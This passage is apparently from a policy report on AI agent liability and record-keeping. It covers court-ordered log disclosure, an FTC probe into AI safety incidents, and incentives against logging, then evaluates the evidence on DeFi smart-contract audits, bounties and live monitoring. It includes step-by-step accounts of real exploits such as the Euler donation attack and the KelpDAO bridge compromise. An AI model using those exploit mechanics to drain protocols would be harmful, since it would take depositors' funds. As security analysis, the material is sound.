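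A court can also order a developer to hand over the logs it keeps. On January 5, 2026, a district judge upheld orders that OpenAI produce a sample of 20 million de-identified chat logs in copyright litigation. OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), so the sample was at most about 0.1% of them. The judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objection and its offer to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

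These rulings concern copyright and chatbots, but agent developers can learn from them that a company can't restrict its logs to the debugging or safety work it kept them for. Judges have also ordered disclosure after violence. In December 2026, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's ChatGPT records confidential. The shooting, in British Columbia that February, killed eight people and injured 27. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge also removed most of the redactions.

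### Knowing about a hazard

In many accident cases, a victim has to prove negligence, or that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and what the defendant knew is often central. Suppose that in March an airline's AI agent mistakenly tries to cancel both seats on a shared booking, and a clerk catches it. The trace goes into a ticket, but nobody fixes the fault. In July the agent does it again and a passenger misses a flight. The March trace gives the passenger's lawyer dated evidence that the developer ignored a warning. Without it, the developer could plausibly call this an unforeseeable accident.

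Ignorance isn't a complete defense, because courts also ask what a careful firm should have known. But proving that a firm should have known about a problem is much harder than producing a ticket showing that it knew.

A developer may therefore be most exposed legally if it buys the $70,000 of tracing for debugging but skips the $50,000 of holds and alert staff, because it accumulates written evidence of hazards that nobody acted on. A cautious lawyer might advise it to buy both or neither.

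### Privacy duties and customers who want nothing kept

Privacy law gives developers a more respectable reason to keep fewer records. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company should collect no more personal data than its purpose requires, a principle called data minimization. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that the logging they recommend conflicts with this principle, and say researchers have not yet studied the trade-off in depth.

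Having people read the logs also creates legal exposure. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action claiming that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). This is only an allegation so far, but any developer that pays people to check flagged sessions could face a similar one.

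Some business customers go further and ask the model provider to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the provider stores nothing by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues point out that this may make it impossible to fully investigate an incident. They see strict eligibility rules as a partial remedy, because the rules could keep out customers likely to misuse the model.

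Even if the provider retains nothing, the airline or the software firm could keep its own copy of each run, and a customer with confidential data may prefer that. But the provider then can't search across all its customers' runs. When Anthropic went back through hundreds of millions of transcripts after the July 2026 incidents, it could search only what it had kept. If a provider learned of a new fault in its model, it couldn't check whether the fault had already harmed a zero-retention customer's passengers.

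### What the FTC asked for

Investigators can demand a company's files before anyone files a lawsuit. On October 14, 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency can use these documents to compare what a company told customers with its own incident files.

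On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the investigation could impose significant costs and lead to changes in the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The probe also covers METR, the outside evaluator (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Giving records to a third party therefore doesn't necessarily keep them from the FTC.

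The dates don't show that the FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI because they were candid about safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the probe opened in the summer, so Anthropic's October report on Claude's actions on real websites can't have started it. The companies' earlier disclosures might have played a part, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, places the probe amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents, which could mean that silence is as legally risky as disclosure.

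### Do developers avoid logging for legal reasons?

The incentive is clear in theory, but there is little evidence that firms act on it. Pfaff and Sanchirico say that firms are "reportedly" reluctant to audit themselves, quoting legal and business commentators, some of whom were arguing for more protection. Their best example is the Coors brewery in Colorado. During a costly review of its own operations, Coors found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review. Those fines explain why another brewer might hesitate to audit itself, but Coors is an example of a firm that did.

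There is even less evidence that developers of AI agents avoid keeping records because of legal risk. OpenAI's tens of billions of stored logs suggest that the business value of records can outweigh the legal risk, at least for a large company. Maatman and colleagues, who advise corporate defendants, recommend building systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, and do not recommend logging less. Zero-retention contracts aren't good evidence of avoidance either, since customers have ordinary reasons to want confidentiality. However, a small developer that decides not to log has no reason to announce why, so some avoidance may go unreported.

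### When records help their owner

A trace can also clear the developer. In the airline's case, it might show that the reservation system can't cancel a single seat, or that the airline had switched off the hold on shared bookings. Suppose full traces link every incident to the developer's agent but show in 40% of cases that someone else was to blame. The developer's share is then 30% (half the loss in 60% of incidents), and its expected payments are $90,000 with the package and $100,000 without it. On these assumptions, traces reduce its payments if they clear it in more than a third of incidents. A developer that trusts its own engineering would therefore be more willing to keep full traces than a careless one.

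Deleting records is risky too. US courts can penalize a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to preserve, and some legal rules presume facts against a party that lacks or withholds records. OpenAI's deletions helped bring about the sweeping order of May 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organizations asked for sanctions in July 2026, accusing the company of deleting ChatGPT logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them for the plaintiffs' content.

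The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. It doesn't cover a developer that never recorded an agent's run, or one that deleted the record on a routine schedule before anyone complained. Penalties for destroying evidence therefore protect traces that already exist, and may slightly strengthen the case for not creating them.

### Separating learning from blame

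Aviation instead gives people who report safety problems some protection from punishment. US pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use them to punish the people who filed them. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The European Union's version, Regulation 376/2014, combines mandatory and voluntary reporting and requires identities to be removed. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as proof that people can be required to report without being punished for it.

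Pollution law offers better evidence on whether protection works. Under a 1995 policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency waived the part of a fine that reflects the violation's gravity if a firm found the problem through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. Repeat violations and those that risked serious harm did not qualify. The policy led firms to report more violations themselves, but these were minor compared with those the agency's own audits found. Getting firms to take part also required substantial enforcement.

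Many states passed their own protections. Some kept audit findings out of court ("privilege"), and others waived penalties ("immunity"). Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution and government inspections, which they attribute to more self-auditing. Sweeping immunity increased both, because firms had less reason to prevent pollution.

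For AI agents, this is a reason to protect reports of near misses while keeping the developer liable for actual harm. The airline's developer could then report the mistake the clerk caught in March without giving future plaintiffs an admission to use against it, but would still be liable for the passenger's missed flight in July. Even so, the EPA's experience suggests that developers would mostly volunteer reports of their smaller failures unless they expected someone else to find the large ones.

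## Whether smart-contract audits reduced exploit losses

An outside audit is one way to make developers expect that someone else will find their large failures. The auditor examines a system and writes a report that others may rely on. Audits of AI agents are too new to show whether they prevent losses, but smart-contract auditors have published thousands of reports since 2017.

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves assets by fixed rules on a blockchain, a ledger that a network of computers maintains. One or more smart contracts make up a protocol, a financial service that runs without a bank or broker. The industry is called decentralized finance, or DeFi. In a lending protocol, some users deposit cryptocurrency and others borrow it against collateral. No employee checks withdrawals, so a flaw in the code can let a stranger take the deposits.

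Protocol developers have incentives much like those of the airline's software firm. They gain by launching early, and nobody can normally reverse a payment once the contract has made it. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2023) reports that the immediate loss from a hack averages more than $20 million and that users bear most of it. Audits are typically voluntary, so each developer decides how much to spend on protecting users' money.

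The comparison has limits. A contract always does the same thing given the same input and circumstances, and anyone can inspect its code on the blockchain. The airline's agent might handle a shared booking correctly one day and wrongly the next, and its model provider might later replace the model. Most smart-contract losses also involve a thief who went looking for a flaw, while the airline's error needed no attacker. Contracts are probably easier to audit than agents, so a weak record for contract audits would be a bad sign for agent audits.

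### How an audit works

The developer and the auditor first agree on a scope, usually particular files in a particular version of the code. Reviewers read the code line by line and run software that looks for common errors. They also run the contract in a test environment and try to attack it. A reviewer might notice that the contract pays out a withdrawal before it lowers the user's balance, which would let an attacker request the same money again and again before the balance changes. (Programmers call this flaw reentrancy.)

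The auditor ranks its findings by severity, the developer fixes some or all of them, and the auditor checks the fixes. Then the auditor or the developer publishes the report. Most audits take between a few days and a month. Across 8,749 reports from 2017 to mid-2023, auditors listed an average of 6.7 issues per report, and developers fixed about two-thirds of the major ones before publication. An audit doesn't guarantee that the code is safe, and about 71% of the reports carried a legal disclaimer.

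The developer pays the auditor a fee that generally doesn't depend on the result. Auditors need no license, and no universal standard governs their work. Prices in those years started at about $250, though several better-known firms started at $5,000 to $9,000. Highly rated auditors reported more than nine issues per audit on average, while the others reported less than one.

Investors seem to value audit reports. Landsman and colleagues cite evidence that audit announcements raise the price of a protocol's token. In 303 cases with price data, mostly from larger protocols, tokens gained an average of 2.8% to 4.6% in the days after a report came out, or 2.2% to 3.4% after subtracting the return on Bitcoin. Prices did not respond differently to reports with many issues than to reports with few, perhaps because a long list can mean either bad code or a careful auditor. This makes it easier for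 a developer to buy the label "audited" without paying for a thorough review, as one would expect in a lemons market.

### Why counting audited victims proves nothing

Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, counted 218 attacks on blockchain protocols between January 2022 and March 2026, and 105 of the victims had at least one public audit. These figures alone don't show whether audits work, because we would also need to know how many audited protocols escaped attack.

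Suppose 900 of 1,000 protocols have audits, and attackers hack 4% of those 900 and 8% of the other 100. That makes 36 victims with audits and 8 without, so 82% of the victims have audits even though audits halve the risk.

Comparing hack rates avoids this mistake, but it can still give the wrong answer if riskier protocols are more likely to get audits. Suppose 500 protocols are complex and 500 are simple. Without an audit, a complex protocol has a 12% chance of being hacked and a simple one has a 2% chance. An audit halves the risk for both. Developers buy audits for 400 of the complex protocols and only 100 of the simple ones.

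Attackers would then hack 25 of the 500 audited protocols (24 complex and 1 simple) and 20 of the 500 unaudited ones (12 complex and 8 simple). The audited protocols look riskier, at 5% against 4%, even though every audit halved the risk. This is selection bias, which arises when those who choose a treatment differ in risk from those who don't.

### Any audit compared with none

Landsman and colleagues tried to remove this bias. The October 2025 version of their study links nearly 10,000 audit reports and bounty programs to protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, along with a list of more than 300 hacks. Of the 4,108 protocols in the main sample, 46% had an audit before launch. About 4% were hacked within six months of launch, the period in which nearly 80% of all hacks occurred.

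Audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of a hack than unaudited ones in an initial regression that adjusted for a protocol's size, the number of blockchains it runs on and other features. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level.

The audited protocols were riskier to begin with. A quarter of them used an oracle (a service that feeds outside data such as prices into a contract), compared with 12% of the others. A third ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. They also typically held about four times as much money, which makes a protocol more attractive to thieves.

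Landsman and colleagues therefore matched 1,425 audited protocols with 1,425 unaudited ones that looked similar on these measures. The difference in the odds of a hack shrank to 16% and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 18% lower odds with an audit to 62% higher. If the matching had removed all of the bias, this result would rule out a typical audit halving the risk. But matching can adjust only for features in the data, and developers may be more likely to buy an audit when they have worries about their code that the data don't record.

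Researchers can get around missing data with an instrumental variable, such as an outside event that changes who gets an audit but doesn't otherwise affect hacks. In August 2022 the FBI warned investors about thefts from DeFi protocols and advised them to check for an independent audit. Landsman and colleagues expected the strongest response from protocols governed by a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which token holders vote on decisions. The audit rate at DAO protocols did rise by 11.3 percentage points relative to the others. If the warning changed nothing else about DAO protocols, any relative change in their hacks must come from the additional audits.

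The study found no significant effect on hacks or losses, but its test had little chance of detecting one. If an audit halved a 4% risk, an 11.3-percentage-point rise in the audit rate would lower the hack rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Across the roughly 330 DAO protocols in the sample, that is less than one hack. The warning could also have led DAO protocols to take other precautions, and the method would wrongly attribute their effects to audits.

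The matched comparison is therefore the better evidence that an average audit does little. It makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

### Better-known auditors

An average that mixes careful reviews with $250 ones may hide a benefit from the careful ones. Landsman and colleagues looked separately at "top-tier" auditors, which they define as the three with the largest market shares over the previous six months. This measures popularity, which they assume reflects quality. About 23% of protocols used a top-tier auditor before launch.

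The table gives their main estimates for hacks. A positive number means more hacks and a negative number means fewer. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. The methods use different scales, so the sizes of the estimates aren't directly comparable.

| Audit | Method | Protocols | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Regression with controls | 3,721 | 0.304 | 0.157 |
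| Any | Matching | 2,356 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
| Any | FBI warning as instrument | 4,108 | 0.382 | 1.582 |
| Top-tier | Regression with controls | 3,721 | 0.371 | 0.181 |
| Top-tier | Correction for who buys audits | 1,849 | 0.173 | 0.254 |
| Top-tier | ChatGPT's release as instrument | 1,627 | −1.710 | 0.323 |
| Top-tier | Mix of blockchains as instrument | 192 | −1.541 | 0.307 |

The benefit of top-tier auditors appears only in the last two rows. Landsman and colleagues found no significant difference between top-tier auditors and the rest when they compared audited protocols with one another and corrected for the decision to buy an audit. The evidence for choosing a top-tier auditor therefore depends on the instrumental variables.

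The main instrument is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues argue that it let teams with public code on GitHub check more of their own work, so they had less reason to pay an expensive auditor. These teams' use of top-tier auditors fell by 17 percentage points relative to other teams. The estimates imply that their protocols then suffered more hacks, which the researchers attribute to the drop in top-tier audits.

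The estimated effect is too large to believe. It would mean that a top-tier audit cuts a 4% chance of a hack to about 0.03%. A code review can't reduce the risk that much, because nearly a third of the attacks Beyer counted had causes outside the code.

ChatGPT may also have affected hacks directly. Attackers could use it to search public code for flaws, and developers could use it to write new code with more flaws. Either would increase hacks at the GitHub protocols regardless of who audited them. The GitHub group is also small. Only 7% of protocols, or about 290 in the full sample, had public code there, and at the average rate only a dozen or so of these would have been hacked. The paper describes the effect on the size of losses as significant, but the standard error (5.145) is nearly as large as the estimate (−5.488).

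Another test uses differences between blockchains. Landsman and colleagues argue that where DAOs were common before ChatGPT, protocols could expect more scrutiny from their communities, so they had less need for a top-tier auditor. This test also links top-tier auditors to fewer hacks and smaller losses. But it covers only 192 protocols, which would include about eight hacks at the average rate, and blockchains differ in many other ways that could affect how often thieves succeed.

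It's plausible that better auditors prevent some hacks, since they find more problems. But these estimates are a poor guide to how many.

### Bounty programs

Landsman and colleagues also studied bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In nearly 100,000 monthly observations, protocols with a bounty program were 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked. The difference grew to 1.7 points when the researchers compared the same protocol with and without a bounty program. Losses were also lower.

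Timing could explain much of this. Most developers start a bounty program after launch, when the most dangerous months may already be over, and the regressions don't adjust for a protocol's age. A hack also raises the chance that a developer starts a program within six months by 15 to 20 percentage points, from about 10%. In those cases, the program would look protective even if it had prevented nothing, because the hack falls in the months without a bounty and the quieter period afterward falls in the months with one.

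The study again uses ChatGPT's release as an instrument, this time for bounties, which GitHub protocols became more likely to adopt after the release. It estimates that a bounty lowers the chance of a hack within six months by 27.9 percentage points. A drop that large is impossible for a typical protocol, since only about 4% are hacked even in the six months after launch.

Both analyses also rely on the same event, ChatGPT's release. If it led the same kind of team to drop top-tier auditors and adopt bounties, the whole change in hacks can't be attributed to either decision alone. The audit analysis implies that hacks at GitHub protocols rose after the release, while the bounty analysis implies that they fell. The samples differ, so these results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that the release isolates the effect of either audits or bounties.

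### Losses that a code review can't prevent

Beyer, who works at the auditing firm Oak Security, compared what auditors report with how thieves steal. The data cover 23,818 findings from 22 auditing firms and the 218 attacks, which cost $7.76 billion. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks together accounted for 37.6% of the findings but only 3.8% of the losses.

Stolen private keys, the secret codes that authorize payments, accounted for 24.4% of losses, and phishing and other deception for 19.5%. Beyer adds attacks through software suppliers and on a protocol's voting system, for a total of 49.6%. Auditors rarely examine the weaknesses behind these attacks, because a conventional audit covers a specific version of the code and not the people and computers around it.

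In the largest theft, for example, attackers took about $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 by tricking staff into approving a disguised change to the contract that held its reserves. An auditor had reviewed the contract, but nobody had audited the screen where staff approved transactions.

The 49.6% figure depends heavily on a few such cases. Bybit is a company-run exchange rather than a protocol, and without it the share falls to about 38%. Beyer describes the $624 million theft from the Ronin Network in 2022 as a theft of keys but leaves it out of the total. Including it would raise the share to about 58%.

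Audits can prevent only losses caused by flaws in the code. If those make up half of all losses, an auditor who finds every flaw can prevent at most half of the total, and one who finds the flaws responsible for half of the code-related losses can prevent at most a quarter. Audits would prevent less if thieves who couldn't exploit the code stole private keys instead.

Beyer argues that audits are "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete", since most of the big failures at audited protocols lay outside what the auditors had agreed to review. Beyer puts nine of the 12 largest failures in this group, but the paper's list of causes supports only eight, because one of the nine, the attack on FEI/Rari, used reentrancy, a well-known code flaw. The four failures in the code still cost about $550 million. Beyer also can't show that audits are effective within their scope, because the paper has no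 comparison group of similar unaudited protocols.

A long list of audit findings doesn't show that audits reduced exploit losses. Beyer cites research by Perez and Livshits on 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers exploited fewer than 2% of them, so many of the flaws auditors find would probably never have cost anyone money.

### A more favorable result

Exponential, a startup that rates the risk of DeFi investments, found that audits were associated with fewer failures. Flanagan reports in *This firm studied DeFi hacks and found riskier protocols share one trait* that protocols without a published audit had a 68% greater chance of hacks and other negative events than those with one.

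The article doesn't describe any adjustment for other differences between the two groups. A team that skips the audit may also be careless with its keys and testing, so its protocol would fail more often even if audits did nothing. Landsman and colleagues' data have the opposite bias, because the audited protocols had riskier designs. Both biases could be present at once, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

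Exponential's lead researcher also told the outlet that most of the protocols with user losses had no audit. Counting unaudited victims is misleading for the same reason as counting audited ones. In Landsman and colleagues' sample, 54% of all protocols had no audit before launch, so we would expect most victims to lack one even if audits made no difference. The article's examples also include Ronin, where attackers stole keys that a code audit wouldn't have protected. Exponential has a commercial interest too. Its *DeFi Yield Renaissance Report* urges investors to use risk-measurement tools, the kind of product it sells.

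The trend in total losses doesn't show whether audits reduced them. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* reports that losses from DeFi protocols fell about 80%, from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, then rose to $680 million in 2025. Auditors' published findings nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to Beyer, but much of that increase came from more firms publishing their reports. A few large thefts also make up most of each year's total, so the trend could have been different if one attack on a big protocol had failed.

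### The missed flaw at Euler

Six security companies had audited the lending protocol Euler Finance, according to Hacken, itself an auditor. In July 2022, its developers added a function that let users donate part of their deposits to the protocol's reserves, according to CertiK's analysis. Unlike a normal transfer of deposits, the function didn't check that the user still had enough collateral to cover any debts.

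Veridise describes two other features of Euler that made it dangerous to let people give their own money away. It let users borrow against their own deposits until the debt reached 95% of the collateral. If an account's collateral then fell short, someone else could take it over at a discount of up to 20%.

In a simplified example of the attack, the attacker puts in $5 and borrows repeatedly against it to build an account with $100 of collateral and $95 of debt. The attacker then donates $30 of the collateral, which leaves $70 against the $95 of debt. Using a second account, the attacker takes over the $70 of collateral in return for only $56 of the debt. The second account is now worth $14, which is $9 more than the attacker put in, and that profit comes from other users' deposits. The first account still owes $39 and has nothing left to pay it with.

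On March 13, 2023, an attacker did this to Euler with flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction, and took about $200 million (date and amount from BlockSec's *DeFi Exploit Analysis*, 2023). Landsman and colleagues note that the attacker returned most of the money after negotiations. Lists of thefts therefore overstate Euler users' final losses.

Omniscia, one of the six auditors, pointed out that the donation function was outside the scope of its audits, CryptoPotato reports. But an outside audit had approved the function's code without finding the flaw, according to The Paypers' *Euler Finance falls victim to a flash loan attack*. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that the reviewer was Sherlock, which also sells insurance to protocols, and that Sherlock took responsibility for missing the flaw.

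Beyer suggests that when a code flaw led to a theft from an audited protocol, the auditors had generally not reviewed the flawed code. That fits Omniscia's audits of Euler, but not Sherlock's. Hacken found that Euler's own tests never covered a donation from an account with debts, a fairly obvious case to test.

The number of audits was a poor guide to safety for Euler's users, because their safety depended on how well one company had reviewed one change, made eight months before the theft. This problem would probably arise more often with agents, since many companies change the components behind them every few months.

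### What a missed flaw costs the auditor

Since most auditors disclaim liability, the main penalty for missing a flaw is lost business. Landsman and colleagues found that a top-tier auditor's market share was 4.2 percentage points lower three months after thieves hacked a protocol it had reviewed, a difference of about a fifth of the average top-tier share. They found no significant loss after six or twelve months. If the dip lasted a full three months, the auditor would lose around 5% of a year's audits. The estimate comes from only six firms, so it's quite uncertain, but it suggests that concern for their reputation gives auditors only a modest reason to look harder.

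Developers respond to large hacks elsewhere in the industry. After six major thefts between 2021 and 2023, new protocols that used oracles became 5.1 percentage points more likely to hire a top-tier auditor and 5.0 points less likely to hire a smaller one, compared with other new protocols. Overall, they switched to top-tier auditors but bought hardly any additional audits.

An auditor's response to a hack may also affect its market share. Three large firms had audited Poly Network before an attacker took more than $600 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a detailed technical explanation within 48 hours, and its market share fell from about 35% to 25% and then recovered. PeckShield posted live updates on Twitter, and its share only partly recovered. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share dropped from between 15% and 20% to below 5%. Landsman and colleagues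 attribute part of the difference to how visible each firm was. One theft involving three firms is too little evidence to establish this, but if they're right, an auditor can win back customers by explaining a hack well, even if it gets no better at preventing hacks.

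## What live monitoring did on public blockchains

Once a contract is live, monitoring takes over from the audit. Public blockchains are unusually easy to monitor because anyone can read every completed transaction. Each protocol comes with something like a full trace, which its developer doesn't have to build and can't delete. Thieves have still taken billions of dollars, so blockchains are a test of what a record achieves when nobody can act on it.

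### One attack, stage by stage

In July 2023, a thief took more than $3 million from the protocol Conic Finance. The thief used a typical method, which was to write a contract containing every step of the attack, put it on the blockchain, and then call it.

An attacker first needs some cryptocurrency to pay fees. *LookAhead* (Ren, He et al., 2024) studied 375 attacking contracts and found that more than 70% had anonymous funding, for example from a mixer, a service that pools many users' money to hide where it came from. A monitor can detect this funding, but honest people use mixers too, so its presence alone isn't enough reason to pause a protocol.

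Defenders have their best opportunity when the attacker deploys the contract, because the plan is now public and the money is still in place. Attackers nearly always withhold the readable source code, but software can partly reconstruct it from the compiled version on the blockchain. In 54% of the cases that Ren and colleagues studied, the victim's address was visible before the attack. The contract aimed at Conic contained the target's address, and the target had an emergency shutdown function. But the attack came only 36 seconds after deployment, too soon for a person to investigate and respond.

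Next the attacker sends the transaction that carries out the theft. On Ethereum, transactions normally wait in a public queue, where a defender can offer a higher fee to get a rescue transaction through first. Attackers can avoid the queue by sending transactions privately to the operators who assemble blocks, as Conic's attacker did. The share of Ethereum attacks that did this rose from 44.4% in the first half of 2022 to 77.8% in the second half of 2023. The public then sees the theft only after it is complete, when a pause can protect only the remaining funds.

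Finally, the thief moves the money elsewhere. Pausing the protocol no longer helps, but other companies and networks may be able to freeze the funds. After a theft from the protocol Balancer in November 2025, the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze suspected attacker addresses within two hours. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that 78.5% of the stolen money on Sonic still escaped, because the freeze blocked direct transfers but not signed approvals that let another address move the funds.

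### How much time defenders had

*SoK* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) examined 181 DeFi incidents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain from April 2018 to April 2022, with total losses of at least $3.24 billion. In 103 of them, the attack took more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to respond. That time averaged about an hour for attacks on flaws in a protocol's financial design.

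The researchers also tested whether defenders could have spotted vulnerable or attacking contracts by comparing their compiled code with code from earlier incidents. Exact matches would have identified 31 vulnerable contracts and 23 attacking ones. These counts overstate the warning defenders would have had, because every exact match between attacking contracts came from within a single incident. At 80% similarity, defenders could have identified 18 later incidents from earlier attacking contracts. The test used only contracts from known incidents, so it doesn't measure how many harmless contracts the 80% threshold would have flagged.

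Protocols rarely acted in the time they had. Of the victims, 87 had a pause control, and 51 of those used it within 48 hours. Only one used it in the first hour, and another 24 within six hours. Zhou and colleagues concluded that protocols probably lacked tools to detect attacks as they happened.

The statistical model linked faster pauses and public disclosure to less harm. It showed no clear benefit from preventive measures, a category that combined audits with merely having a pause control. The sample is small, and slow attacks may cause smaller losses and be easier to interrupt, so the model doesn't prove that faster pauses reduced losses.

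### Better detectors and their false alarms

Detection has improved since then. Ren and colleagues trained software to recognize attacking contracts and ran it live on Ethereum for about three weeks in August 2024 and early 2025. It flagged 129 of the 23,463 new contracts it examined. Two weeks after each period, the researchers confirmed that attackers had used 26 of the 129. The software had flagged 24 of those before the attack. In the other two cases, the attacker deployed the contract and used it within the same block.

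About four out of five alarms were therefore false or unconfirmed. The software had wrongly flagged only 0.16% of harmless contracts in earlier tests, but attacks are so rare that even a low error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Many false alarms came from traders who exploit price differences, because their contracts resemble those of thieves.

The live test also prevented no losses, because the researchers only recorded the alarms. In one case, the software took less than seven seconds to flag a contract that named its victim, and the attacker waited 96 seconds before taking $8,700. The 26 attacks took just over $150,000 in total, which is about $1,200 per alarm. If a protocol had paused after each alarm, and each pause had cost honest users more than $1,200, the pauses would have done more harm than the thefts. To be worth running, a monitor has to catch rare, large attacks.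 Elem and Talmon found that fewer than 50 incidents made up about 80% of the losses that emergency powers might have reduced.

Researchers report more impressive results when they replay old attacks. *DeFiFusion* (2026) reports that its system found 222 of 225 past price-manipulation attacks. *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025) estimates that its system could have rescued $405.71 million from 20 past attacks, with false alarms on 0.074% of transactions. But that system has to disrupt a theft before the thief's transaction enters a block, which is hard if the thief avoids the public queue.

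A false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a false positive. *GenDetect* (2026) reports finding 682 known incidents and 56 new ones in real Ethereum transactions, with a 3% false-positive rate. Its search also returned 1,862 trades by bots that profit from the order of transactions, but *GenDetect* doesn't count these as false positives. If it did, more than 70% of the results would be false alarms. The search took 77 hours, so it shows that software can find past attacks, but not that anyone could have stopped them.

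### Why protocols hesitated to install pause controls

Users choose DeFi partly because no company can block their withdrawals. A pause control gives somebody that power and creates another key to steal or misuse. It can also lock out thousands of honest users because of one thief or a false alarm. The protocol MakerDAO, now called Sky, retired its emergency shutdown system partly because someone might trigger it maliciously.

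Spreading emergency powers among more people makes abuse harder but slows the response. Elem and Talmon identified 601 exploits in which these powers could have applied, and found that someone had used them in 130. In the 52 cases with the best data, small groups of keyholders typically contained the attack in about 30 minutes, and appointed councils in 60 to 90 minutes. Community votes took days or weeks. These times start from the first credible alert, so they leave out any time before anyone noticed the attack.

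Elem and Talmon express the trade-off as a formula. In simplified form:

expected cost = loss of trust + chance of attack × (response time × loss per minute + disruption)

Suppose a protocol is worth $500 million and holds $200 million in deposits. Installing a pause key lowers its value by 1%, or $5 million, because some users distrust the keyholders. There is a 4% chance of an attack that drains $1 million a minute. Without the key, the attack would drain all the deposits. With it, the keyholders would stop the attack after 30 minutes, and the pause would cause $2 million in disruption. The expected cost is $6.28 million with the key and $8 million without it, so the key is worth having.

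If the thief can take all $200 million in one transaction, however, the pause comes too late. The expected cost then rises to $13.08 million with the key and stays at $8 million without it. The formula assumes losses grow steadily, but in many DeFi thefts they don't. Elem and Talmon also warn that nobody can measure the loss of trust with much confidence. The developer may also weigh these costs differently from society, because a lower token price hurts the developer directly, while users bear most of the losses from a theft.

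As a compromise, some protocols let the pause power expire. Balancer did this, which limited its response to an attack in November 2025. The same flaw affected older pools, whose pause periods had ended, and newer ones, whose periods had not. After a monitoring firm, Hypernative, detected the attack, the team paused the newer pools but could not pause the older ones. The pause could protect only money the attacker had not yet reached, and Payment Expert (2025) reports total losses of $128.64 million. Check Point Research found that the theft ran while the attacker's contract was being deployed, so watching for suspicious new contracts wouldn't have helped.

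A pause can do more when the stolen assets are still inside the protocol. In September 2025, a thief tricked a user of the lending protocol Venus into handing over control of a large position. Hypernative (2025) says that it warned Venus, which wasn't a customer, and that the team paused operations within minutes. Venus then forcibly liquidated the thief's position and recovered the funds in under 12 hours, according to The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim* (2025).

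Six months later, Venus had a warning and apparently didn't act on it. Rekt's *Venus Protocol* reports that an attacker had spent nine months building up a large holding of one token, and that community members had flagged the address as suspicious. On March 15, 2026, the attacker used the token as collateral to borrow about $14.9 million, a figure from BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026). The attacker had broken no rule until then, so pausing Venus would have halted every user because of a suspicion.

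### The KelpDAO exploit

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency. Its bridge held rsETH on Ethereum and released it when someone sent the same amount back from another blockchain. The bridge relied on a single outside verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, to confirm these transfers. The verifier read the other blockchain through a set of servers and signed a message if the transfer was real.

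The attack began on March 6, 2026, when hackers tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malware. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which attributes the attack to North Korea, the hackers used the developer's access to alter two of the servers. On April 18 they knocked the outside servers offline, so the verifier read only the altered ones. At 17:35 UTC the verifier signed a message for a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, in one transaction.

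OpenZeppelin, a security firm, points out that the contracts worked as written. The weakness was in how KelpDAO had configured the bridge and in servers that a code audit doesn't cover. LayerZero says KelpDAO had cut the number of required verifiers from two to one. KelpDAO says a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation.

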